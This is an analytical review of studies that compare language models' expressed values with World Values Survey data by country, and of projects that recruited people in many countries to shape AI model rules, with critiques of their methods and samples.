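$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

A score of 1 means the two match exactly, and 0 means they have no answer in common. A model's similarity to a country is its average score over all questions.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. If these were the only two possible answers, the model's similarity score would be 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. Most Americans would have agreed with the model, but their score would be only 0.55 because Americans were divided and the model was almost certain. A low score can therefore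 reflect a model's certainty as well as disagreement.

Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues found much the same with a different method. They gave five OpenAI models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and measured each model's distance on the map from 107 countries and territories. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

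Tao and colleagues instructed the models to answer as "an average human being". The average person doesn't hold Finnish values, so the result could mean that GPT-4o is inaccurate about what people are like, that it didn't follow the instruction, or both. The researchers also caution that a model's survey answers may not predict its behavior in ordinary conversation.

### Fifty-five divisive questions

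*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested conversation as well as survey answers. The study used 55 World Values Survey questions on sexual morality, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and economics, chosen mainly because national averages differed most on them. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, answered each question five times and was instructed to choose the option that "best represents your view".

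Pourdavood then rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, the survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is. In the rewritten version, a parent from a traditional family says their 19-year-old son has just come out as gay, and they are torn because the grandparents want him told it is wrong. Claude received each request once without a country and 12 more times, each opening with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of a different country. This produced 715 replies. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4 read each reply and estimated where its advice fell on the original survey scale.

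For the survey answers, Pourdavood calculated how closely Claude's scores correlated with each country's averages.

| Country | Correlation with Claude | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (1st of 89) | 0.861 | 0.769 to 0.918 |
| Netherlands | 0.846 | 0.745 to 0.909 |
| New Zealand | 0.844 | 0.742 to 0.908 |
| United States (14th) | 0.769 | 0.627 to 0.861 |
| Pakistan | 0.289 | 0.018 to 0.521 |
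| Libya (last) | 0.284 | 0.012 to 0.517 |

The gap between Germany and Libya is too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is much less certain because the intervals for Germany and the United States overlap a good deal.

A high correlation between Claude and Germans means that they tend to score high and low on the same questions, but their answers can still differ. If a country's averages on three questions were 6, 5 and 4 and a model answered 9, 5 and 1, the correlation would be 1, even though the model's views were far stronger. The questions also have scales of different lengths, from two points to eleven. Unless a researcher adjusts for this, the longer scales alone produce some correlation with every country, and Pourdavood doesn't mention adjusting for it in this calculation. The ranking still seems sound, because a comparison of full answer distributions gave nearly the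 same order.

### Is Claude more extreme than any population?

Pourdavood's most striking claim is that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds". On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. Some examples:

| Question | Scale | Claude | Lowest and highest national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12 and 9.02 |
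| Is the death penalty justifiable? | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67 and 7.18 |
| Do men make better leaders? | 1–4 | 4 (strongest disagreement) | 1.73 and 3.69 |
| Would you object to drug addicts as neighbours? | 1–2 | 2 (no objection) | 1.01 and 1.64 |
| Income equality | 1–10 | 2 | 4.37 and 9.37 |

The comparison is between one respondent and national averages, which are less extreme than individual answers. On the question about drug addicts, a person can answer only 1 or 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so every respondent falls outside the range. The same is true of anyone who answers 1 or 10 on homosexuality. If 80 percent of people in a country answer 10 and the rest answer 5, the average is 9, and four in five residents have given a more extreme answer than any national average in the survey.

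In nine of the ten examples that Pourdavood tabulates, Claude chose an end of the scale, which a national average can reach only if everyone in the country gives that answer. The exception is income equality, where Claude chose 2. That is well below the lowest national average, but many individuals could have chosen it too.

A fairer test would count how many of the 47 answers fall outside the national range for individual Germans or Danes in the survey's records. Claude might still stand out, since it gave the most tolerant answer to all eight questions about neighbours, and few people may be so consistent. Pourdavood's data can't be used for this test because they come from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains only national distributions.

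The results also depend on the choice of questions. Pourdavood deliberately picked divisive ones, reasoning that agreement with everybody reveals nothing about a model's culture. This makes sense for ranking countries, but the share of 31 in 47 therefore does not apply to values in general, or to the everyday requests, such as help with a budget or a flat tyre, that make up much of ordinary use.

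Even so, a model differs from one opinionated person in how many people it advises. On 40 of the 47 questions, Claude gave the same answer all five times, at a setting that allows its wording to vary. A Dane with firm opinions advises a few friends and relatives, who can also ask someone else, but Claude gives its view to everyone who asks, so its lack of variety matters more than its distance from any national average.

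### Did the constitution cause it?

Pourdavood suggests that the constitution is responsible. A principle such as "Choose the response that is least discriminatory" sets no limit, so a model that follows it consistently will reach the end of the scale. Training on people's ratings should instead pull a model toward what a typical rater likes. The explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of the constitution from the effects of the mostly English text Claude was first trained on and the rest of its training.

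Two additional tests don't help much with this. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15 to 44 percent, but its answers hardly changed on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction. So the instruction didn't create the values. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave very similar answers, but Anthropic trained both models, so they share much more than a constitution. A better test would compare models that differ only in their constitutions, as Huang and colleagues did with the public and standard models.

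Evidence from other companies' models counts somewhat against the constitution as the main cause. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, using two other models to score how far the advice favoured the individual over family and community. Claude and GPT-5.4 favoured the individual by almost exactly the same amount, and Gemini by about half as much. Most of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues compared also favoured the individual. If models from several companies share this tendency, something they have in common, such as their training text, probably explains part of it.

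Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with national survey averages and found the widest gap for Nigeria. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because a model's rating of advice and a rescaled survey average aren't in the same units. The survey questions also match the advice topics only loosely, with attitudes to divorce standing in for attitudes to arranged marriage. Japan is more individualist than the United States or Germany on this survey measure. The advice to Japanese users was less individualist than the survey predicted, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the models, but a flawed survey measure could equally explain it.

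### What happens when the prompt names a country

Researchers have named countries in prompts for two purposes. Some ask the model to answer as a person from Egypt would, which tests what it knows or assumes about Egyptians. Others write prompts in which a user says she lives in Egypt and asks for advice, which tests whether the model treats her differently.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country would often brings its answers closer to those of people there, but it also produces caricatures. In Durmus and colleagues' study, about 31 percent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would respond, the model gave that answer a probability of 74 percent. Its stated reasons were that Russians tend to be conservative about sex and that Orthodox Christianity forbids it outside marriage. Asking questions in Russian without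 naming the country had little effect, and the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

Tao and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt brought the answers of OpenAI's more recent models closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 percent of countries. Naming Jordan reduced GPT-4o's distance from that country from 4.10 to 0.36. But the model's default answers were already close to Finland's, and naming Finland increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

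A user who only mentions her country may see little difference in the advice she gets. In Pourdavood's test, naming one of the 12 countries shifted the advice by an average standardised effect of 0.108, ignoring direction. The usual threshold for a small effect is 0.2. Bangladesh had the largest shift, at 0.174, and no single country's shift was statistically significant.

These averages may understate the change, because the scales run in different directions. A higher score means a more permissive answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable, but a less permissive one on whether homosexual couples make good parents. If naming Egypt made the advice more traditional on both questions, the first score would fall and the second would rise, and the shifts could cancel out. Pourdavood coded the advice on the original scales and doesn't describe reversing any of them for this calculation.

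Pourdavood compared 545 combinations of question and country. Claude's coded advice didn't change in 407 of them, moved toward the named country's survey average in 83, and moved away from it in 55. Claude wrote only one reply for each combination, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Overall, Claude showed a slight tendency to adapt, but it usually took the same position wherever users said they were.

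The tone hardly varied by country either. About 61 percent of replies set out several perspectives but leaned toward one, and 30 percent gave a clear recommendation. Only 3.5 percent left the matter to the user's culture or values. Claude was most direct about gender and family, where it gave a clear recommendation in 80 percent of replies.

Jeripity Venkata reports much larger effects from a sentence such as "I am from India", all of them toward family and community. The standardised effect was 0.55 for Claude, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.21 for Gemini. Part of the difference from Pourdavood's result may come from the scoring. Jeripity Venkata measured every dilemma on one scale from collectivist to individualist, so shifts in the same direction add up instead of cancelling. But the comparison without a country had only ten replies per model, and the two models that scored the advice agreed only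 moderately (correlation 0.575). The studies also used different versions of Claude and different dilemmas, so it remains unclear how far a model's advice shifts when a user names a country.

If models fail to adapt to users in other countries, a lack of information about those countries is unlikely to be the reason. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model to estimate how people in 40 named countries would split on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. The estimates generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but they were several years out of date and rarely reflected a country's change of direction. A model can therefore estimate roughly what Egyptians think and still not use that information when an Egyptian asks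 for help. The study tested only these estimates, so it doesn't show which values the newer models express when nobody mentions a country.

### How far to trust the measurements

All of this assumes that a model has values stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five leading models of the time by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change alters the meaning of a question, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Such a change could therefore make a model's answers resemble those of a different country.

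They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. GPT-4o did show such a ranking when they forced it to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test on 12 models and calculated how much of each result was noise. For a model $m$ and a question $q$, their ratio is

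$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the variation when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the variation when the wording of the instructions changes, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that they could score. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, more than half of GPT-4o's original distance from Jordan.

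Every model they could place on the map, including models from China, still fell in its self-expression half. These results are compatible because the ratio divides by the differences between models, not between countries. Suppose all 12 models answer between 8 and 10 on a question where national averages run from 1 to 9. With an error of one point, we can't tell which model is the most permissive, but all of them are still at the permissive end. The models' general lean toward self-expression is therefore much better established than any model's exact position or nearest country.

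The study also shows that Claude's consistency on a repeated prompt may not hold when the wording changes slightly. Pourdavood repeated one wording five times and got 10 out of 10 on homosexuality every time. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same question with thirty versions of the instructions, and its answers to 25 of the other 29 versions differed from its answer to the first. On most of the ten questions, though, Claude's answers varied less than those of the typical model in the study.

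The task a model is working on can affect its stated preferences more than the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Some choices were between countries, such as which has cooler people, and others were between outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. Changing the task significantly altered the models' preferences between countries in 37 percent of comparisons. Rewording, which the researchers tested on only one model, did so in 10 percent. Claude was the most sensitive to changes of task.

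The models' broad priorities were similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their rankings of outcomes. The finer order was less stable, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically more than doubled from the task where it was lowest to the task where it was highest. All five models were also more favourable to richer countries when they had no task than on average. A bare questionnaire is therefore just one setting among others, and few users send Claude one. A student in Lagos who wants help with an essay on marriage may get different values from those Pourdavood measured.

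### A model can be unrepresentative at home too

Claude is an American product, but the United States came 14th in Pourdavood's ranking, behind Great Britain, Sweden and others. Researchers who used other models and measures have ranked it higher. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that the United States was the most closely aligned country, by a wide margin, across all the models it covers. The rank depends on the models, the questions and the formula, and the United States could place higher than 14th within Pourdavood's own intervals. But on the questions in the table, Claude's answers are far from the American average by any measure, because they fall outside the range of all the countries' averages.

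These studies therefore don't show what happens when a developer asks only Americans. Sonnet 4 was not one of the two models in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, and its answers don't show what the American public would have chosen. If its answers resemble any Americans' answers, they may resemble those of a particular group. Pourdavood cites earlier work that found language models closest to liberal, college-educated Americans. A developer who surveyed a representative sample of Americans and followed the results closely might produce a model more traditional than Claude and closer to opinion in many other countries.

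If Pourdavood is right about the cause of the models' extreme answers, recruiting in more countries would not remove them either. Suppose large majorities in 90 countries voted that an AI should avoid discrimination. The developer would write the same principle, train on it in the same way, and could get the same answers at the end of the scale. The choice of countries affects which principles a developer collects, but how extreme the model's answers are depends on the training.

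### The same advice for everyone

Suppose two parents whose sons have come out write to Claude, one from Sweden and one from Egypt. If Claude encourages both to support their sons, a universalist can call this equal treatment. The son in Egypt matters as much as the son in Sweden, and he shouldn't get a worse outcome because most of his compatriots disapprove of him. The Egyptian parent may not share the majority's view, and may have asked a chatbot instead of the grandparents for that reason. A model that adjusted its values to the country could be as wrong about this parent's views as the earlier model was about Russians' views on sex before marriage.

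A pluralist can object that the same advice disregards the family's circumstances. Openly supporting a son may lead to an awkward dinner for a Swedish parent, but elsewhere it could expose the son to violence or arrest, or cut the family off from relatives it depends on for money. The parent may also want to keep their religious convictions while staying close to their son, and advice that treats those convictions as an obstacle will be of little use to them. Pourdavood, who sets out both readings, adds that taking a user's social reality into account need not mean endorsing harmful practices.

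The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because a model can give advice with the same aim for both sons but different steps. It could advise the Egyptian parent to reassure their son privately, check the law and be careful about which relatives they tell. This would address most of the pluralist's concern about danger while keeping the universalist's concern for the son. It would not satisfy a parent who believes that homosexuality is wrong and wants help saying so.

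Pourdavood's data can't show whether Claude already does this, because the model that coded the replies recorded only how justifiable the advice implied homosexuality to be and how firmly Claude gave it. A reply that urged support and warned about the police would score the same as one that urged support and suggested a family dinner. To find out whether users in riskier places get advice they can safely follow, researchers would have to read the replies for their practical content, preferably with people who live there.

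## How have studies recruited people across countries?

To find out whether a parent in Egypt could safely follow Claude's advice, researchers need people in Egypt to read it, and readers there are harder to recruit than Americans. No company sells a panel of the world's adults. Researchers therefore recruit through existing channels, usually a website where people do paid tasks or a developer's own list of users, so people those channels don't reach can't take part.

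For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people to chat with language models and rate the replies. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank replies it had prepared, then used the rankings to revise its Model Spec. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* regularly brings people together online to discuss AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports interviews that a version of Claude conducted with the company's users.

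| Project | Participants | Countries | Languages | What people did | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 paid online workers | 38 | English | Rated replies in their own conversations | None directly; the data are open to developers |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 recruits | 19 | English for reading, any for explaining | Ranked four replies to each request | Changes to the Model Spec |
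| Global Dialogues, pilot | 1,200 online recruits | 68 | 8 | Discussed questions about AI | None directly; meant to inform developers and tests of models |
| Claude interviews | 80,508 Claude users | 159 | 70 | Described hopes and fears | Informs Anthropic's work, with no specific change announced |

### Paid workers who choose the topic

Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, which also supplied the Americans for the moral graph study. Participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject that divides people in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and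 continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

This design lets people outside the United States raise their own concerns, whereas participants in the moral graph study were all asked about abortion, homework and the January 6 riot. When participants could choose the subject, those from every other region brought up abortion less often than Americans did. The drawback is that people who discuss different subjects rate different replies, so a gap between their ratings may not reflect a difference in values. Kirk and colleagues looked for conversations on the same subject. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people had all asked whether God exists. Across such clusters, people still disagreed about which replies were good.

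The models' popularity varied by region. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. However, Kirk and colleagues found that groups of 100 participants were too small to separate the top ten models reliably. The American and British samples needed at least 300 people each, which left at most 900 for everywhere else. Some regional groups were therefore probably not much larger than 100, and a shift of seven places could be partly chance. Rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked well when people discussed controversial topics but not when they could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the reverse.

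PRISM's survey also tested an assumption behind much of value elicitation, that people want a model to share their values. Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. Value alignment averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides of the middle. Many people may therefore care more about getting a correct answer than about getting one that matches their outlook, at least when asked in the abstract.

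Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, which limited the countries they could study well. Prolific could match a sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity only in the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere, its workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. The researchers therefore opened 33 separate national studies, one wherever more than one eligible worker was available, and set quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants. Quotas can only limit how many people take part, so they don't make a handful of workers representative of their country. The final sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

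The choice of platform also limited the analysis. In their most direct test of what happens when some people choose for others, Kirk and colleagues let different groups pick a favourite model and calculated how well the choice would suit everyone else. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that scored slightly better with the population as a whole than those picked by representative groups of 100, but worse with Americans who were not white. The researchers ran this experiment only on their American and British samples, because only these were representative, so it excluded participants from all other countries.

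Paying all 1,500 participants cost roughly £16,000. Each earned about £10.50, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes. Platform fees, running the models and the researchers' time cost extra, but a developer who can afford a national survey could also pay participants abroad. The bigger obstacle is that in many countries few people have signed up to do the work.

### From rankings to the Model Spec

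OpenAI researchers set the topics in advance and used a model to write requests for which the best reply is a matter of opinion. One asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a parent wanted help talking to their child "about our beliefs on being gay". Participants saw between five and 20 requests, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices, in their native language if they wished. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. All had to be able to read English.

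Few people would read the whole Model Spec for a survey, so OpenAI gave it to one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told the model to rank the same replies as participants did, following what the document implied. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

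The 80 percent agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, and that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what GPT-5 had already learned about people's preferences. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If it still agreed with people nearly 80 percent of the time, the study would have shown very little about the Spec.

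An overall average can also hide low agreement in one country. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 participants lived in Kenya and agreed with the ranker only 60 percent of the time. If everyone else agreed 81 percent of the time, the overall figure would still be about 80 percent.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where people and the ranker differed, and drafted changes to the Spec. The ranker then re-ranked the replies under each draft, and OpenAI kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the manual version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported each one. Nobody could read a million people's answers this way, but the researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as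 that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. The company distinguishes clarifications, where people want something the Spec already intends but states poorly, from changes of principle. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a clarification that allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. It did not adopt two changes that participants had supported. It kept its limits on political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

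The refusal on political content is easy to defend. A participant who sees one request for a campaign message aimed at young mothers has little reason to consider the effects of a million such requests. OpenAI says its study captured what people wanted in single conversations and left out such wider effects. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also commits to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". Still, the public has limited power, because its requests succeed mainly when they clarify what the company already meant. OpenAI adds that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher levels of authority. Participants therefore have the least influence over the rules that no user can switch off, and people in other countries have the most at stake in those rules.

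Differences between countries could also be lost at an earlier step, because OpenAI looked for preferences that were "shared across the crowd" and left disagreements among participants to future work. A change that nearly all the Indian participants but few of the others wanted would not have counted as shared. OpenAI also chose the requests, which shaped what participants could object to. It never showed them the final proposals to check whether it had understood their views, though it could have, since many later returned for another study.

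Before this, OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that early insights from these pilots directly informed some changes to the spec, although the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### The reasons behind a ranking

A ranking alone doesn't show why someone preferred a reply, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used further answers from the participants in the August study. After each ranking, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this), and they could also write their own. Language models filtered out unusable entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The researchers published all of these, along with a shorter version in which a model, with human review, kept up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for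 each request.

The shorter list of criteria loses some of the disagreement that makes an international study worthwhile. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list has one criterion in favor of relevant Islamic context and another against moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short list leaves out both and includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality.

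For the parent who wants to discuss "our beliefs on being gay", the short list requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. It also requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. Many parents in Egypt, and some in the United States, would not consider a reply that affirmed this to be neutral. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among the people they surveyed.

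Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria predicted the choices of people who had not helped write them. They wrote new replies to 140 of the requests and scored each by how well it met the criteria. Then 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries ranked the replies. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The criteria therefore seem to work about as well for newcomers as for the people who helped write them. But there were fewer than ten newcomers per country on average, so the criteria could fail badly in one country without much effect on the overall result. The team also used the scores to diagnose how five versions of GPT-5 differ.

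### Interviews with a company's own users

Anthropic recruited participants through Claude.ai, which already reached people in nearly every country. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account to an interview, and 80,508 people took part. Anthropic describes the interviewer as a tool that talks to people in their own language. It asked everyone the same questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", and followed up based on their answers. Claude sorted the answers into categories and rated each person's overall attitude to AI on a seven-point scale.

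Two thirds of those interviewed were positive about AI, and the share was at least 60 percent in every country. Anthropic rated 35.6 percent of participants in Western Europe as negative, compared with 24.2 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa. People in poorer regions were also less likely to worry about jobs and the economy, the concern that best predicted someone's attitude toward AI. About 18 percent of participants in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, twice the share in Western Europe.

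People's hopes also differed by region. In Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, more people wanted help starting a business, often because they had no other access to money or staff. An entrepreneur in Uganda said investors rarely fund Africans, so his only chance was to build technology that works. Fourteen percent of participants in Central Asia and 13 percent in South Asia put learning first, compared with 8 percent worldwide. North Americans and Australians more often wanted help managing busy lives. Participants in East Asia were the most likely to hope for personal transformation (19 percent) and financial independence (15 percent), and some linked financial independence to a duty to support their parents.

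North Americans worried about weak regulation more often than average, and Western Europeans about surveillance and privacy. Only 7 percent of East Asians mentioned surveillance, the lowest share of any region, while 18 percent worried that AI would weaken people's ability to think. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that East Asians are more concerned with AI's personal effects than with who controls it. That may be right, but people in some places may also be less willing to discuss surveillance with an AI company's interviewer.

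These differences are between Claude users, who are a more select group in some countries than in others. Claude use per working-age person is far lower in Nigeria than in Singapore, so a Nigerian user is more likely to be an unusually keen early adopter. Anthropic also makes this point, and adds that job losses may seem remote where few workplaces use AI yet. So if Africans in the sample are more hopeful than Europeans, this could reflect differences in the general population, in who uses Claude, or in how far AI adoption has progressed.

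The interviews have a more basic limitation for writing rules, because Anthropic asked about AI in people's lives and hardly about how a model should answer. Two of the fears come close to that question. Almost 12 percent complained that AI is too restricted or paternalistic, and almost 11 percent that it is too agreeable and fails to push back. A developer can see that both complaints are common, but not which requests people have in mind, so it could not tell where Claude should be less restrictive and where it should push back. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The follow-up it announced is another study, on whether Claude improves its users' wellbeing over time.

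### Discussion across borders

In the projects so far, each participant answered alone. Someone who has heard only one side of a question may answer differently after hearing the other, and Gabriel's standard for a real consensus, discussed earlier, requires that people hear one another first.

Global Dialogues adds some discussion at low cost. The Collective Intelligence Project recruits people through Prolific and brings them together on Remesh, where they answer open questions and react to one another's answers. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes. At PRISM's rate of pay, paying all 1,200 pilot participants for an hour would cost about £11,000. An in-person assembly usually lasts for days and also has to pay for travel, rooms, meals and interpreters. Global Dialogues costs less partly because its sessions are shorter, but an hour gives a thousand people little time to question an expert or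 change their minds.

Each round repeats some questions so that researchers can follow opinion over time, and adds others from companies, governments and civil society groups. Partners can also commission a round on their own subject, such as AI and faith or relationships between people and AI. The project invites partners to become a "committed audience", as OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute did for its earlier assemblies in 2023 and 2024. They promise to take the public's views into account, but not to follow them.

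Repeated rounds are useful because opinions about AI may change. In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, including the one behind the moral graph, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams were chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams saw public opinion change often, even from day to day. If researchers survey Brazil in March and India in May, some of the difference between the results may be due to news in between. Discussion also reveals conflicts that it does not resolve. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that each of its sessions included a small group who strongly opposed any limit on which questions an assistant may answer, and that majority votes produced outcomes this group rejected.

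Meta's Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, give people more time. Participants take a survey, read briefing materials that set out both sides, discuss them in small online groups and put questions to experts. They then retake the survey so researchers can measure how much discussion changed their answers. The 2023 forum on generative AI involved about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. However, each group needs a common language, and people who share one often live in the same country, so a Brazilian participant may hear arguments from other Brazilians but none from Germans.

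The 2021 Global Assembly brought together people from all over the world to discuss climate change. Its organisers chose locations by a lottery that favoured populous areas. Local organisations approached residents there in person, and a second lottery picked 100 members from the people they found. The local organisations then helped members get online and follow the discussion in their own languages. This method reaches people who would never appear on Prolific, and it could work just as well for rules about AI. But a group of 100 can include at most one or two people from most countries, and each member costs far more to recruit and support than a participant in an online survey.

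### How many countries is that?

The number of countries reported for an international study is often misleading, because it can include countries represented only by emigrants. OpenAI's participants originally came from more than 50 countries but lived in 19, and PRISM's were born in 75 but lived in 38. OpenAI's participants included people originally from China, Iran, Russia and Syria, but none of these is among the countries of residence that it names. Emigrants' views can be valuable but, as with Indian Americans, may differ from those of people who stayed.

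Participants are also spread unevenly. One way to allow for this is a formula that political scientists use to count the parties in a parliament, so that a tiny party doesn't count as much as a large one. If $s_c$ is the share of participants who live in country $c$, the effective number of countries is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_c s_c^2}$$

If every country has an equal share of participants, this measure equals the number of countries. In OpenAI's study, a third of the participants lived in the United States. Even if the other two thirds were spread evenly over the remaining 18 countries, the sum of squared shares would be $(1/3)^2 + 18 \times (1/27)^2 \approx 0.136$, which gives about 7.4 countries instead of 19. In PRISM, the American and British samples together made up at least two fifths of participants, so its 38 countries count as 11 at most.

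Spreading people evenly across countries can leave too few in each for precise national estimates. The Global Dialogues pilot had an average of 18 participants per country. Even if all of them were random samples, a national figure near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so a country where 70 percent of people support a rule could easily appear divided. Zhang and colleagues instead surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries, which is enough to study each of the five but leaves out all other countries. Separately, they had annotators in five countries make 233,319 comparisons between replies.

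Anthropic's study was far larger but still had few participants in some regions. About 38,000 of its 80,508 participants were in North America or Western Europe. About 2,000 were in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 percent of the world's population but supplied under 3 percent of the interviews. Fewer than 500 were in Central Asia. Researchers can learn a great deal about what African users hope for from 2,000 interviews, but those interviews hardly affect the worldwide percentages Anthropic reports.

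Recruiting many people from a country doesn't by itself make the sample representative. If a thousand Kenyans take part because they read English, own a laptop and do paid tasks online, researchers learn a lot about Kenyans of that kind. Applying the results to other Kenyans requires the same assumptions as applying American results to Brazil.

### Who is still missing

People without an internet connection are the hardest to include. Most of the teams that OpenAI funded had serious trouble recruiting them, because the platforms the teams approached didn't reach such people or weren't available where they lived. Their views still matter in a study of chatbots, because they can be affected by a model that a relative, nurse or official uses on their behalf. Some will soon be users themselves, since ChatGPT's user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and developers are now writing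 the rules that will apply to them.

Many people with internet access don't use AI, and studies that recruit online tend to miss them too. Some grant teams found that online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI, and that optimists also approved more of how models behave. A survey of such recruits could make a model's current defaults look more popular than they are. Anthropic's Public Record survey similarly found that the 6 percent of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on its list. Among people who never use AI at work, 62 percent feared becoming mentally dependent on it, compared with 46 percent of those who use it there every day. Anthropic has so far surveyed non-users only in the United States, and its interviews abroad included none.

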